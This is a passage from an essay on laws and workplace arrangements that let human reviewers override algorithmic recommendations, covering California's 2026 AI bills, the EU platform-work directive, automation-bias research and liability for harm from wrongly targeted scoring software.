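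An app's software might propose suspending couriers who deliver too slowly, many of whom work in a hilly district. Under Article 10, a person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. If the reviewer keeps 40 hill couriers on in one month, her manager is not allowed to discipline her for it. The company must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, it must take steps that may include changing the system or no longer using it. This gives the reviewer's 40 corrections some chance of leading to a better target for the software.

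The protection covers only staff whose job is oversight, so a dispatcher who objects on her own initiative may fall outside it. EU governments have until 2 December 2026 to adopt national laws that implement the directive. How well these laws protect reviewers will depend on the penalties governments choose and on who has to prove why a reviewer lost her job.

### Clinical judgement in California

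California Governor Gavin Newsom acted on several human-review bills on 30 September 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had pressed for nine AI bills and won seven. The two they lost would have protected health care workers.

AB 1979, one of the bills Newsom signed, requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent clinical judgement when software informs a patient's care. The bill also bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed professionals and from directing unlicensed staff who do that work, according to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary of the new laws by the law firm Holland & Knight. Scheduling and appointment reminders are exempt. The Medical Board of California and other licensing boards can enforce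 the law as a matter of professional conduct.

AB 1979 will keep a clinician in the process, but "reasonable steps" could mean many things. A hospital might write a policy, hold a training session and leave its targets as they are. A lawyer could argue that a hospital which marks nurses down for overriding automated recommendations has not taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgement. That seems right to me as common sense, but the law doesn't expressly forbid the penalty, so a licensing board or a court would have to accept the argument.

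Independent judgement also depends on information. Lee, the doctor who mistook the cost score for a measure of illness, used her own judgement but had no reason to doubt the ranking. A companion law, SB 503, requires developers to give deployers documents on a system's intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance, which would help somewhat. As Holland & Knight describe it, these documents go to the hospital, and Lee would see them only if the hospital passed them on.

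SB 503 does apply to the people who choose a system's target. Developers and deployers must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with known or foreseeable risks of worse access, care or outcomes for legally protected groups, and must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Since 2019, anyone selling a cost-based ranking would have difficulty claiming that its effect on Black patients was unforeseeable. But the law would not cover a target that fails people because they live far from a clinic, unless those people also differed in race, age or another protected characteristic.

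### Dismissals that "primarily" rely on a score

Under SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to the National Law Review. If the employer relies *primarily* on one, a human must corroborate the decision. An employer who gives the system less weight than that has no duty to corroborate. The law is therefore weaker than the ban on relying on AI to fire someone that CBS News describes in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

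The law doesn't define "primarily relies". A manager might give a productivity score 40 per cent of the weight and three other factors 20 per cent each, which makes the score the largest single factor but less than half of the total. Or the software might flag 50 of 1,000 workers, and a manager might then study those 50 personnel files carefully and dismiss ten people. The score carried little weight in her final choice, but the other 950 workers were never at risk. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the business group CalChamber complained of undefined standards before the bill passed. Employers have some reason to be cautious, because once someone shows that a system was part of the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

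Holland & Knight say that the reviewer must corroborate the decision with other evidence. The National Law Review quotes looser wording, which lets the reviewer use either "the data that was collected or used to produce" the output or other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, the employee's work or witness interviews. The difference matters when the objective is wrong, because the looser wording allows a reviewer to check the output against only the data behind it.

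Johnson's report has a good example. Nicolle Pillion answers patients' phone calls at the health system Kaiser Permanente, and she says that technology designed to score her empathy causes her trouble because she has a hoarse voice. Consider what would happen if an employer wanted to discipline a worker like her over a low score. A reviewer who went back to the sound measurements behind the score would find that her voice really was hoarse and that the software had processed it correctly. The score would pass. A reviewer who asked patients whether she had been kind to them might find that the software was measuring the wrong thing. Both reviews appear to satisfy the law. (Newsom also signed a ban on using biometric data to predict workers' emotional states, which may restrict some tools of this type.)

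Under SB 947, an employer may not use an output for a decision if the human reviewer can't corroborate it or concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". "Misleading" could cover a score that is accurate but measures the wrong thing. The law expressly protects workers who use their rights under it, complain or cooperate with an investigation. It seems to offer no such protection to a manager who declines to corroborate a dismissal her boss wants, at least until she alleges a violation.

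The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager four hours at $60 an hour, it costs $240, so an employer considering only that penalty would save money by skipping the review whenever the chance of having to pay was below 48 per cent. Punitive damages and lawyers' fees may increase the risk. A critical article in the National Law Review notes that workers can't sue on their own behalf for lost wages or distress, and must either rely on the state or sue on its behalf for civil penalties. The law doesn't cover gig workers, and a union contract that meets certain conditions can waive it.

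Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. According to the National Law Review, he objected to its "overly broad restrictions" and to notice requirements that would have applied to even the most innocuous tools.

### What AB 2575 would have changed

AB 2575 would have added the protection that AB 1979 lacks. Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced it with the backing of the California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation.

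The first would have barred employers such as hospitals from retaliating against workers in direct patient care for overriding a clinical recommendation or for relying on one. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. Covering both choices was sensible because a penalty for either would push workers away from what they believe is right for the patient.

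The other part of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits. When software contributes to an injury, its developer or the hospital may argue that a nurse's failure to override it was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The bill would have barred that defence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), which analyses the April version of the bill, shows that defendants could still have presented evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The nurse could therefore have shared the blame, but a developer could not have escaped liability merely because she failed to stop the software's mistake. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

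The nurses' case drew on both parts. Ortega argued that employers press health workers to defer to software, and that they risk professional and legal blame when they follow a recommendation that fails. This is the moral crumple zone described earlier, with added pressure to comply. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" in the union's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*.

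The bill's opponents included the California Medical Association, hospitals, health plans and technology firms. The bill protected clinical judgement, but many doctors own or run practices, and early versions gave those practices new duties. The coalition objected that the bill would cover tools that had worked well for years, such as basic medication alerts. Technology groups also attacked a clause that forbade employers to use technology to "replace or limit" professional judgement. They said that radiology software that screens images for tumours already replaces some of a radiologist's judgement, and that patients benefit.

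In April, Ortega accepted a long list of amendments, which dropped the "replace or limit" clause and the duty to inform patients. The bill still required hospitals to tell staff about a tool's inputs, limitations and known biases, which would have given a doctor like Lee some grounds for doubt. Hospitals were still fighting that requirement in August, but Holland & Knight's summary of the bill that reached the governor doesn't mention it, so it had probably been removed before the bill got there.

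The amendments also narrowed the ban on retaliation to action "based solely" on an override or on reliance. The word "solely" helps employers. If a hospital dismisses a nurse who has overridden twelve recommendations and arrived late twice, it can say that the lateness played some part. She then loses because the overrides were not the sole reason. Even if Amber Lynch's job at naviHealth had counted as direct patient care, a ban with this wording might not have helped her, because by her own account the company also fired her for late paperwork.

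The hospitals' strongest complaint concerned patient safety. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), sent to senators on 18 August, said that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override automated recommendations, and would expose a hospital to liability if it responded to a clinician's error with peer review or discipline. The association's *Bill Tracker* adds that the ban on such responses would have applied even when a patient was harmed.

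This overstates what the bill did. The April amendments kept a worker's duty to meet the applicable standard of care, so a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for bad care. But poor care and an override can be the same act. If a nurse dismisses a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the patient dies, the hospital may say it is punishing her for poor care while she says it is punishing her for the override. Settling the dispute requires a medical judgment about whether a competent nurse could have dismissed that warning.

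LegiScan's *CA AB2575* records a Senate vote of 18 to 10 for the bill on 28 August, with 12 senators absent or abstaining. This was three short of the 21 votes the bill needed. Senators agreed unanimously to reconsider, and the bill then passed both houses.

Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979 and SB 947. Holland & Knight report that he thought the "solely" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. The word "solely" had been added as a concession to the bill's opponents. The objection about expertise is fairer, but it looks fixable. The legislature could have had a licensing board or a panel of clinicians advise the commissioner on the medical question and left the employment question to her.

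Neither reason applies to the part about lawsuits. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) notes that the veto message doesn't discuss that part, so nobody outside the governor's office knows whether Newsom objected to it. He praised the bill's aims and asked legislators to try again, and he leaves office in January. He had also vetoed an earlier bill on health technology and workers' rights (LegiScan, *Assembly Bill No. 858*, 2022).

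### The federal Right to Override Act

The proposed Right to Override Act combines all three kinds of rule. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that Markey spoke of nurses who can't override software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away".

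Health care employers would have to adopt a policy that lets professionals override the software's output in good time when they judge this appropriate for the patient. They would have to train staff in how the software was developed, where it may be biased and how to override it. They would also have to set up a committee that meets quarterly and has at least as many non-managers as managers, and review feedback about outputs that staff frequently override. Of the American proposals, this one comes closest to giving staff a way to report a wrong objective as well as a bad recommendation.

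The ban on retaliation is broader than California's would have been. It covers poor performance reviews, worse schedules and missed promotions as well as dismissal. It also covers people who make coverage decisions for insurers, so it would apply to work like naviHealth's. An employer would find it hard to defend a performance target tied to predicted days if a reviewer could show that the target led to a bad appraisal for overriding the prediction.

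The standard of proof also differs. An employer may not act against a professional because of an override, and complaints to the Department of Labor would follow the burden of proof used in aviation whistleblower law. The nurse with twelve overrides and two late arrivals would need to show only that the overrides contributed to her dismissal. The hospital would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her for the lateness alone.

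| | AB 2575 | Right to Override Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker must show | The override or reliance was the sole reason | The override was a contributing reason, in complaints to the Department of Labor |
| Protects reliance as well as overriding | Yes | No |
| Who would enforce the ban on retaliation | Labor Commissioner | Department of Labor, states and the worker's own lawsuit |
| Effect on injury lawsuits | Bars the superseding-cause defence | Leaves malpractice and negligence claims against the clinician in place |

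Newsom's objection about expertise would also apply to the Department of Labor. The federal bill partly avoids the problem by protecting an override that is appropriate "in the judgment of the health care professional". An official would then ask whether the nurse sincerely believed the override was right for the patient, which is easier to determine than whether it was right. But this standard would worry hospitals more, because sincere people make bad decisions. The bill leaves that risk to malpractice law, so a patient could still sue a nurse who is protected from her employer.

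Employers could not share data about an individual's overrides, except to inform patients or in legal proceedings. This would stop managers from circulating the kind of ranking Ines fears, but it would also make it harder to find out who overrides well. A hospital could still study pooled results.

### Can people do what these laws ask of them?

All of these rules assume that a person with enough authority and protection will catch a useful share of bad recommendations. Ben Green disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies.

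1. Governments allow agencies to use risky software on the condition that a person oversees it.
2. This makes the software safe only if the person can tell good recommendations from bad ones and corrects the bad ones.
3. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice and bring in biases of their own.
4. The faults therefore remain, but the promise of oversight makes the software look acceptable, and it gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame.

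A rule requiring human review can increase errors if it leads an agency to adopt software it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose an agency makes 60 wrong decisions per thousand before buying any software, and the software alone would make 100. A reviewer corrects 20 of those errors but wrongly overrides 5 good recommendations, which leaves 85. An evaluation that compares 85 with 100 will show that the reviewer reduced errors. But if the agency would not have dared to use the software without a reviewer, the rule has in effect allowed errors to rise from 60 to 85.

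Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for the decision and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it. Ines's county would have to state that its software predicts last year's hours, and someone from a village without care workers could object before the software made its first recommendation.

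The evidence on people's abilities is less bleak than Green's argument requires. Allegheny County's call screeners and the supermarket managers who moved orders to quieter days had useful knowledge and some freedom to act on it. Green could reply that his proposal allows for this, since an agency with such evidence could present it. The disagreement is then mostly about who should produce the evidence, and it seems reasonable to expect the agency that wants to use the software to do so.

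Some legal scholars accept much of the criticism but want to improve oversight rather than rely on it less. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), argue that lawmakers put people into automated processes without deciding what role those people should play. A reviewer might be there to catch errors or to listen to an applicant, and someone who is poor at spotting mistakes can still listen well. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI* (2023), suggests treating overseers as fallible office-holders who need checks of their own, such as a duty to give reasons.

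Approval in advance can also fail. Robodebt went to Australia's Cabinet before it began. Public review might have exposed its legal flaw, but probably only if the government had published its lawyers' advice. Green's plan covers governments, so it wouldn't apply to a private hospital or insurer. A county with approval would still need someone to notice the man whose circumstances nobody had foreseen. I don't see why a legislature should have to choose between testing the software beforehand and protecting Ines afterwards.

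Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus on developers does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how many files a person must clear each day. The duty is also hard to enforce, because when a caseworker approves a wrong figure, an inspector can't easily tell whether she was biased, was rushed or honestly agreed with it.

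Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. Awareness alone seems a weak remedy, since the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of AI training and planted errors still misled them. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the act, so a standard that treated a warning label as sufficient would give them little reason to do more.

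## Which working arrangements make refusal practical?

These laws mostly leave employers to decide how many files a caseworker handles in a day and what happens after she objects. Employers can make refusal easier in several ways, though most of these take staff time, and most remove only one of several obstacles.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An employer can ask staff to record their own judgement before the software shows its recommendation. Ines would read the file, enter the hours she thinks the man needs, and then see the proposed 8. If she had entered 18, the gap would give her reason to doubt the recommendation. Her first figure would also show later whether she had reached the same answer independently or accepted the recommendation against her own judgement.

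*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two ways of giving AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the advice along with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the second group 65 per cent. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 per cent. Radiologists who saw the advice immediately reported 20 per cent of findings just below that threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it. For those who decided first, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent, so the flag influenced them less.

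Reducing the AI's influence did not clearly improve decisions. Accuracy was 91 per cent in the first group and 90 per cent in the second, and the experiment was too small to detect a difference that small. On the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, those who decided first were correct somewhat more often when the AI was wrong (66 per cent against 62) and somewhat less often when it was right (94 against 96). They revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional judgements.

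Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. Those who diagnosed first and then consulted a language model scored 82 per cent, and those who consulted it from the start scored 85 per cent, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI did about 9 points better. Deciding first took about a minute longer per case. That difference could also be chance, but if real, it would add half an hour to Ines's thirty files. The model was supposed to analyse each case independently, but the transcripts suggest that the answers doctors had pasted in influenced it. The county would therefore have to hide Ines's figure from the software too.

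The tools in both studies were usually right about what the doctors wanted to know. Reducing a tool's influence should help more when its target is wrong, but neither study tested that.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that one person judge the case without ever seeing the AI's advice. If that person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this arrangement with ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest, by pairing judgements that people had made without advice. On average, this arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting one person decide with the AI's advice.

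| When the AI disagreed with the first person | One person, advised by the AI | A second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: how often the decision-maker sided with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: how often the decision-maker rejected it | 80% | 47% |

Using a second person raised accuracy by about 10 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was wrong. The arrangement did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. If those two differences stayed the same, the arrangement would lose its advantage once the AI was right less than about 53 per cent of the time. A county that checks its software against last year's hours could easily think the software's accuracy was well above that level when it wasn't.

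People deciding independently often made the same mistakes as the AI, which is why the second person caught so few of them. That might not happen when the AI pursues the wrong objective, because a doctor who reads a chart for signs of illness has no obvious reason to repeat errors that come from predicting cost. Berger and colleagues didn't test this, and their simulation can't show how people would behave if they knew they were settling a disagreement. The arrangement needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, which would be 7 to 15 of Ines's thirty files.

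An employer could also withhold some recommendations. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) describe this as forcing the person to make an active decision.

### Screens that make people stop and think

Deciding first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick judgement so that the person thinks the case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes two other forms, in which software delays its recommendation or shows it only on request.

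These steps are meant for people who have reasons to doubt a recommendation but don't consider them. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explanations of its recommendations. However, people rated the most effective designs lowest, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. An employer would therefore have to keep using a step that staff dislike and that might do little for those who most need it.

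Putting more information on the screen is a gentler approach, but it may just make people agree more. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct 75 per cent of the time. Richer interfaces made participants more likely to follow correct advice, but for each percentage point gained, they became 0.88 points less likely to reject wrong advice. A drop of 1 point would have meant they were simply agreeing more often, whether or not the advice was correct. Accuracy still rose by about half a point for each point gained (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.53), because most of the advice was correct. If only 40 per cent had been correct, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy slightly.

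A prompt to reflect can't supply missing facts either. "Why might this figure be wrong?" won't help Ines if she doesn't know what the software predicts. "Was this client able to get all the care he needed last year?" would help a great deal, but someone has to discover the fault before writing that question.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as for refusing

When an office asks for reasons only for overrides, refusing a recommendation is more work than approving it. If a written reason takes Ines three minutes, changing ten doubtful figures adds half an hour to her work, while approving them adds nothing. She will probably let the smaller errors go. The office can remove this difference by asking for the same kind of reason for approvals too.

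Writing a reason for every file would take 90 minutes a day, and people would soon be pasting in the same sentence. Instead, the software could pick one file in five at random after Ines has decided and prompt her to explain that decision, which would take about 18 minutes a day. For the rest, she could choose from a short list of reasons. She wouldn't know in advance which files the software would pick, so she would need a reason for each one. "The software recommended it" shouldn't count, because the explanation is meant to record what she saw in the client's file.

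*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation among the steps that have reduced overreliance. That supports asking people to explain acceptance as well as refusal, though it doesn't show that requiring reasons for both makes them more willing to refuse. People can also invent reasons for a decision they made on other grounds, but this is harder if they had to record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation.

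### Enough time to check

An employer that adds checks without allowing time for them will get superficial checks. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a three-month study of a water utility where repair crews had to inspect their vehicles before every shift. One operator said that inspecting everything properly could take a two-person crew two hours. Crews expected comments from supervisors if they took that long, so they gave the slower items less attention.

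The county can estimate a caseload limit from the work it expects. Suppose Ines works 450 minutes a day, an ordinary file takes 10 minutes, and one client in ten needs a home visit that takes another two hours. Thirty files would take 300 minutes before any visits, leaving time for only one of the three visits needed. Including visits, the average file takes 22 minutes, so the limit should be about 20 files a day. Handling the same number of clients at 20 files a day instead of 30 would take 50% more caseworkers.

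That is expensive, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect, such as research suggesting that Spanish police relied more on VioGén's risk levels when they were busier. If the county can't pay for it, it should at least stop calling thirty approvals a day human review. A limit also has to apply to each day's work, because with only a monthly average, a manager can still send Ines forty files on a Monday and expect her to catch up later.

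### Stopping work without permission

Car factories have a well-known way for ordinary workers to refuse, and Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) describes how it works at Toyota. A worker who can't complete a step properly pulls a cord or presses a button, without asking anyone first. A team leader comes over before the car is due to move on, and they try to fix the problem together. If they can't, the line stops when the car reaches a fixed position, and the plant then looks for the cause. Workers have the authority to pull the cord, and the team leader gives them help and a better option than letting the fault pass.

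Workers may not use a cord even when they have one. Schifferes (2007), in *The triumph of lean production*, reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. He blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The figures aren't adjusted for plant size or the number of faults, but those would hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

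Someone also has to be free to answer the signal. Lean Blog quotes a worker at a plant owned by Hino, then part of the Toyota group, who wrote in 2019 that team leaders were usually covering a station themselves and couldn't help. This is one anonymous review, so it is weak evidence about car plants in general, but it shows how an employer can keep the cord without keeping anyone free to respond to it. A county could do the same by giving Ines a "request review" button but leaving her supervisor with a full caseload.

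Early airline courses in crew resource management, which teaches cockpit crews to work as a team, focused heavily on assertiveness. According to Havinga and colleagues, some courses made trainees more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but research has not found that this training as a whole improves safety.

One reason may be that crews were already speaking up. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) studied cockpit recordings. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same name, someone raised a safety concern in all but two of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, but some crew members dismissed or ignored the concern. The recordings leave out flights on which a warning prevented an accident, so they don't show that speaking up is useless. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025)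 analysed 45 flight-deck transcripts and concluded that engaging with a concern helps a crew understand the danger accurately. An office that trains Ines to object should therefore also train her supervisor to engage with her objections.

People use their authority to stop work when stopping is easy. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) ran ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and found that stopping depends on working conditions as well as individual willingness. At the water utility, operators who worked alone handed over some or all of the work in almost half of the jobs the researcher observed. They didn't have to justify themselves, and a crew with better equipment could usually take over. They saw handing over as a way of getting the job done properly rather than as defiance. The researcher went out with only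 six crews, so other workplaces may differ, but Havinga and colleagues reasonably suggest that employers should give workers another way to complete the job.

Offices differ from factories and water utilities in who is harmed when work stops. When a car worker stops the line, the company loses production and managers notice at once. But the man may go without care if Ines stops a file, and nobody else in the office notices. Even the water crews carried on with urgent jobs when no other crew was free. Ines therefore needs a safe temporary decision, such as giving the man 15 hours straight away while a supervisor has two days to settle the final figure.

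Handing the file to someone else also won't correct a wrong objective. The water crews rarely stopped work over safety checklist items they considered impossible for any crew, because the next crew would have faced the same problem. Another caseworker who took over the man's file would see the same 8 hours unless someone changed the formula.

### Using refusals to correct the objective

A county could use its caseworkers' refusals to find out whether the formula is wrong:

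1. Caseworkers log the recommendation, their decision and the reason, including anything they knew that the software didn't.
2. Each month, an analyst looks for groups of clients whose recommendations caseworkers often change in the same direction.
3. The county checks any pattern against an outcome other than the proxy.
4. The result goes to a named person who can change or withdraw the software and must reply in writing by a set date.
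5. If the objective was wrong, the county reviews earlier cases, including those where caseworkers accepted the recommendation.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations a month, including 120 for people in villages where care agencies can't find staff. Caseworkers raise 48 of those 120 figures (40 per cent) but only 44 of the other 880 (5 per cent). The difference between the groups is a cause for concern, though the overall rate of about 9 per cent would not be on its own.

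The pattern doesn't prove that the caseworkers are right, since they may just feel sorry for people in remote places. The county shouldn't check their judgment against the hours clients go on to receive, just as a hospital shouldn't judge overrides of a cost-based ranking by cost. It could instead ask nurses who haven't seen the software's figures to assess a random sample of clients in both groups. If the nurses find that the villagers need about twice what the software proposes, and that its figures are about right elsewhere, the county has good evidence against using last year's hours as a target. It should then look again at the 72 villagers whose figures no caseworker raised.

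*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar route in a hypothetical hospital that uses a tool to look for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports, and a clinical safety officer reviews patterns across cases. A committee can limit the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and notify the vendor. The paper also works through a hiring example and finds that two official overseers might each rely on the other, which is a good reason to name one person.

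Poland's government dropped a profiling tool that job centre staff disliked. Staff changed so few profiles that a log of overrides would have shown almost no disagreement, but the government's own evaluation recorded their dissatisfaction. Their complaints may have made the government less inclined to save the scheme, but the Constitutional Court's ruling against it probably mattered more.

An office where staff are too afraid or too busy to override the tool can't rely on a log alone and also needs to ask them what they think of it, preferably without recording their names. Outsiders may also have to test the tool. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the cost model by analysing records, not by collecting doctors' objections, and then worked with the manufacturer on a new target. A log can help improve a tool as well as reveal its faults. In the supermarket study, the researchers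 used managers' changes to build a better ordering method. The same approach in a welfare office would also copy any prejudice in the caseworkers' changes, so the county would still need the nurses' assessments.

### Favouritism, and logs used against staff

One fair objection to discretion is that it lets people treat similar clients differently. Ines might give more hours to people she likes, and a stricter colleague might give everyone fewer. Software treats clients with identical data the same way, which is an advantage if the target is right, but with the wrong target it consistently gives too few hours to everyone in the villages.

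The county can prevent some favouritism by assigning files at random and making caseworkers hand the files of friends and relatives to a colleague. To measure inconsistency, it could give a few files each month to two caseworkers who don't see each other's answers. If their figures for the same client differ by six hours on average, the office needs clearer standards, however good each person's written reasons sound. Clients also need a way to appeal, since they may notice unfair treatment that the office misses.

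Staff also have reason to worry about a log of overrides, because an employer can use it against them. Havinga and colleagues note that policies giving workers the authority to stop work often require them to pledge to use it, which lets the employer hold them accountable after an accident. A manager could similarly accuse Ines of overriding too often, or of approving a figure she should have questioned. McLaughlin and Spiess mention studies that use records of workers' departures from an algorithm's advice to increase compliance. Greater compliance is useful if the advice is good, but it would increase the effect of a bad target.

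The county could protect caseworkers who override the software by giving analysts the records without names and barring managers from using override counts in appraisals. Legal protection against retaliation would make that rule harder to break. But complete anonymity would also protect a caseworker who favours her friends. Someone outside the caseworkers' chain of command could keep the names and release them only after a complaint, or when a pattern is too large to be chance. Experienced caseworkers could then review a random sample of the named caseworker's files, including those where she followed the software. If they looked only at overrides, a caseworker could avoid scrutiny by accepting every recommendation.

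## Who is blamed and who pays when a recommendation causes harm?

A log of overrides can reveal a wrong target, but usually only after the software has affected many people. Suppose patient B, who lost the last place in the care management programme to patient A, spends two weeks in intensive care and wants compensation. Under American law she has four possible claims: against the doctor for negligence, against the hospital for its staff's negligence, against the hospital for its own negligence, and against the developer for a defective product.

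### Suing the doctor

To win a negligence claim, B must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor did less than a reasonably competent colleague would have done, and that this caused her injury. The doctor did not choose the score's target, so she is not at fault merely because it was wrong. B has to argue that a competent doctor would not have relied on the score.

That argument would probably fail against Lee, who had no way of knowing that the score predicted spending. It is stronger against Marsh, who deleted the note explaining this, and strongest against Novak, who read the note and followed the ranking anyway. B would normally need another doctor to testify about what competent doctors do. If most hospitals in the area use the same ranking, that witness may say competent doctors follow it. A widely used tool can therefore protect doctors who follow it from liability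 and increase the risk for those who don't, even if it predicts the wrong thing.

Causation is even harder to prove. Suppose 40 in 100 patients like B need emergency care without the programme and 28 need it with the programme. The programme would have spared 12 of those 40, so there is a 30 per cent chance that it would have spared B. Courts usually ask whether the doctor's conduct more likely than not caused the injury, and 30 per cent falls short. All 40 patients could sue and lose, although the wrong ranking harmed about 12 of them. Many American states soften this rule in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, but usually for only a fraction of their losses.

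Some decision-makers can't be sued for damages. American judges are immune from such claims over their rulings, so a defendant whom a judge wrongly jails based on a risk score can appeal but can't make the judge pay.

### Suing the hospital

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This gives B a defendant with money, but she still has to prove that an employee was negligent. If Lee has a good excuse, the hospital can use it too. Also, many American doctors are independent contractors, and hospitals often don't have to pay for contractors' mistakes.

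B may do better by claiming that the hospital was itself negligent in choosing, testing or supervising the software. Under this claim, a bad objective can count as fault if B proves that a careful hospital would have chosen a different target, or at least asked the supplier what the score predicted.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose an independent check of the target costs $40,000, and a serious fault would cause $2 million of harm. If the chance of finding such a fault is 10 per cent, the check prevents $200,000 of expected harm, and the hospital should pay for it. A hospital that put the chance at 1 per cent in 2013 would have expected to prevent only $20,000 of harm, so skipping the check might have been reasonable. After Obermeyer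 and colleagues published their study in 2019, a hospital would struggle to defend such a low estimate for a cost-based score.

B also has to find out what the hospital knew, and most of the evidence is in the hospital's files. An override log would help her if it showed that doctors had reported the problem for a year and nobody had replied. The hospital's lawyers might therefore advise against keeping one. But a hospital that investigated the problems recorded in its log would have good evidence that it had been careful. American law also shields some internal safety reviews from disclosure.

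### Suing the developer

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product. They don't have to show that anyone was careless, at least in theory, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

A product can be defective because the factory made one copy badly, because the design makes every copy unsafe, or because the manufacturer gave inadequate warnings. The cost model had no manufacturing fault, since every copy predicted cost as its developer intended. B would have to argue that using cost as the target was a design defect or that the developer should have warned hospitals about it.

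*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the two tests Florida's courts use to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

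A tool with the wrong target could fail either test. A doctor who sees a "risk" score could reasonably expect it to measure illness. Obermeyer and colleagues trained alternative models on the same data, changing only the target, and those models are very strong evidence of an alternative design. The developer's best reply is that Florida law judges a design by what was known when the manufacturer made the product, and in 2013 the industry judged these tools by how well they predicted cost.

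The developer could have avoided the failure-to-warn claim with a label that read "predicts next year's spending". For drugs and medical devices, American courts generally allow manufacturers to warn doctors instead of patients. If they treated software the same way, a sentence in the manual might protect the developer, and the doctor would have to explain why she ignored it.

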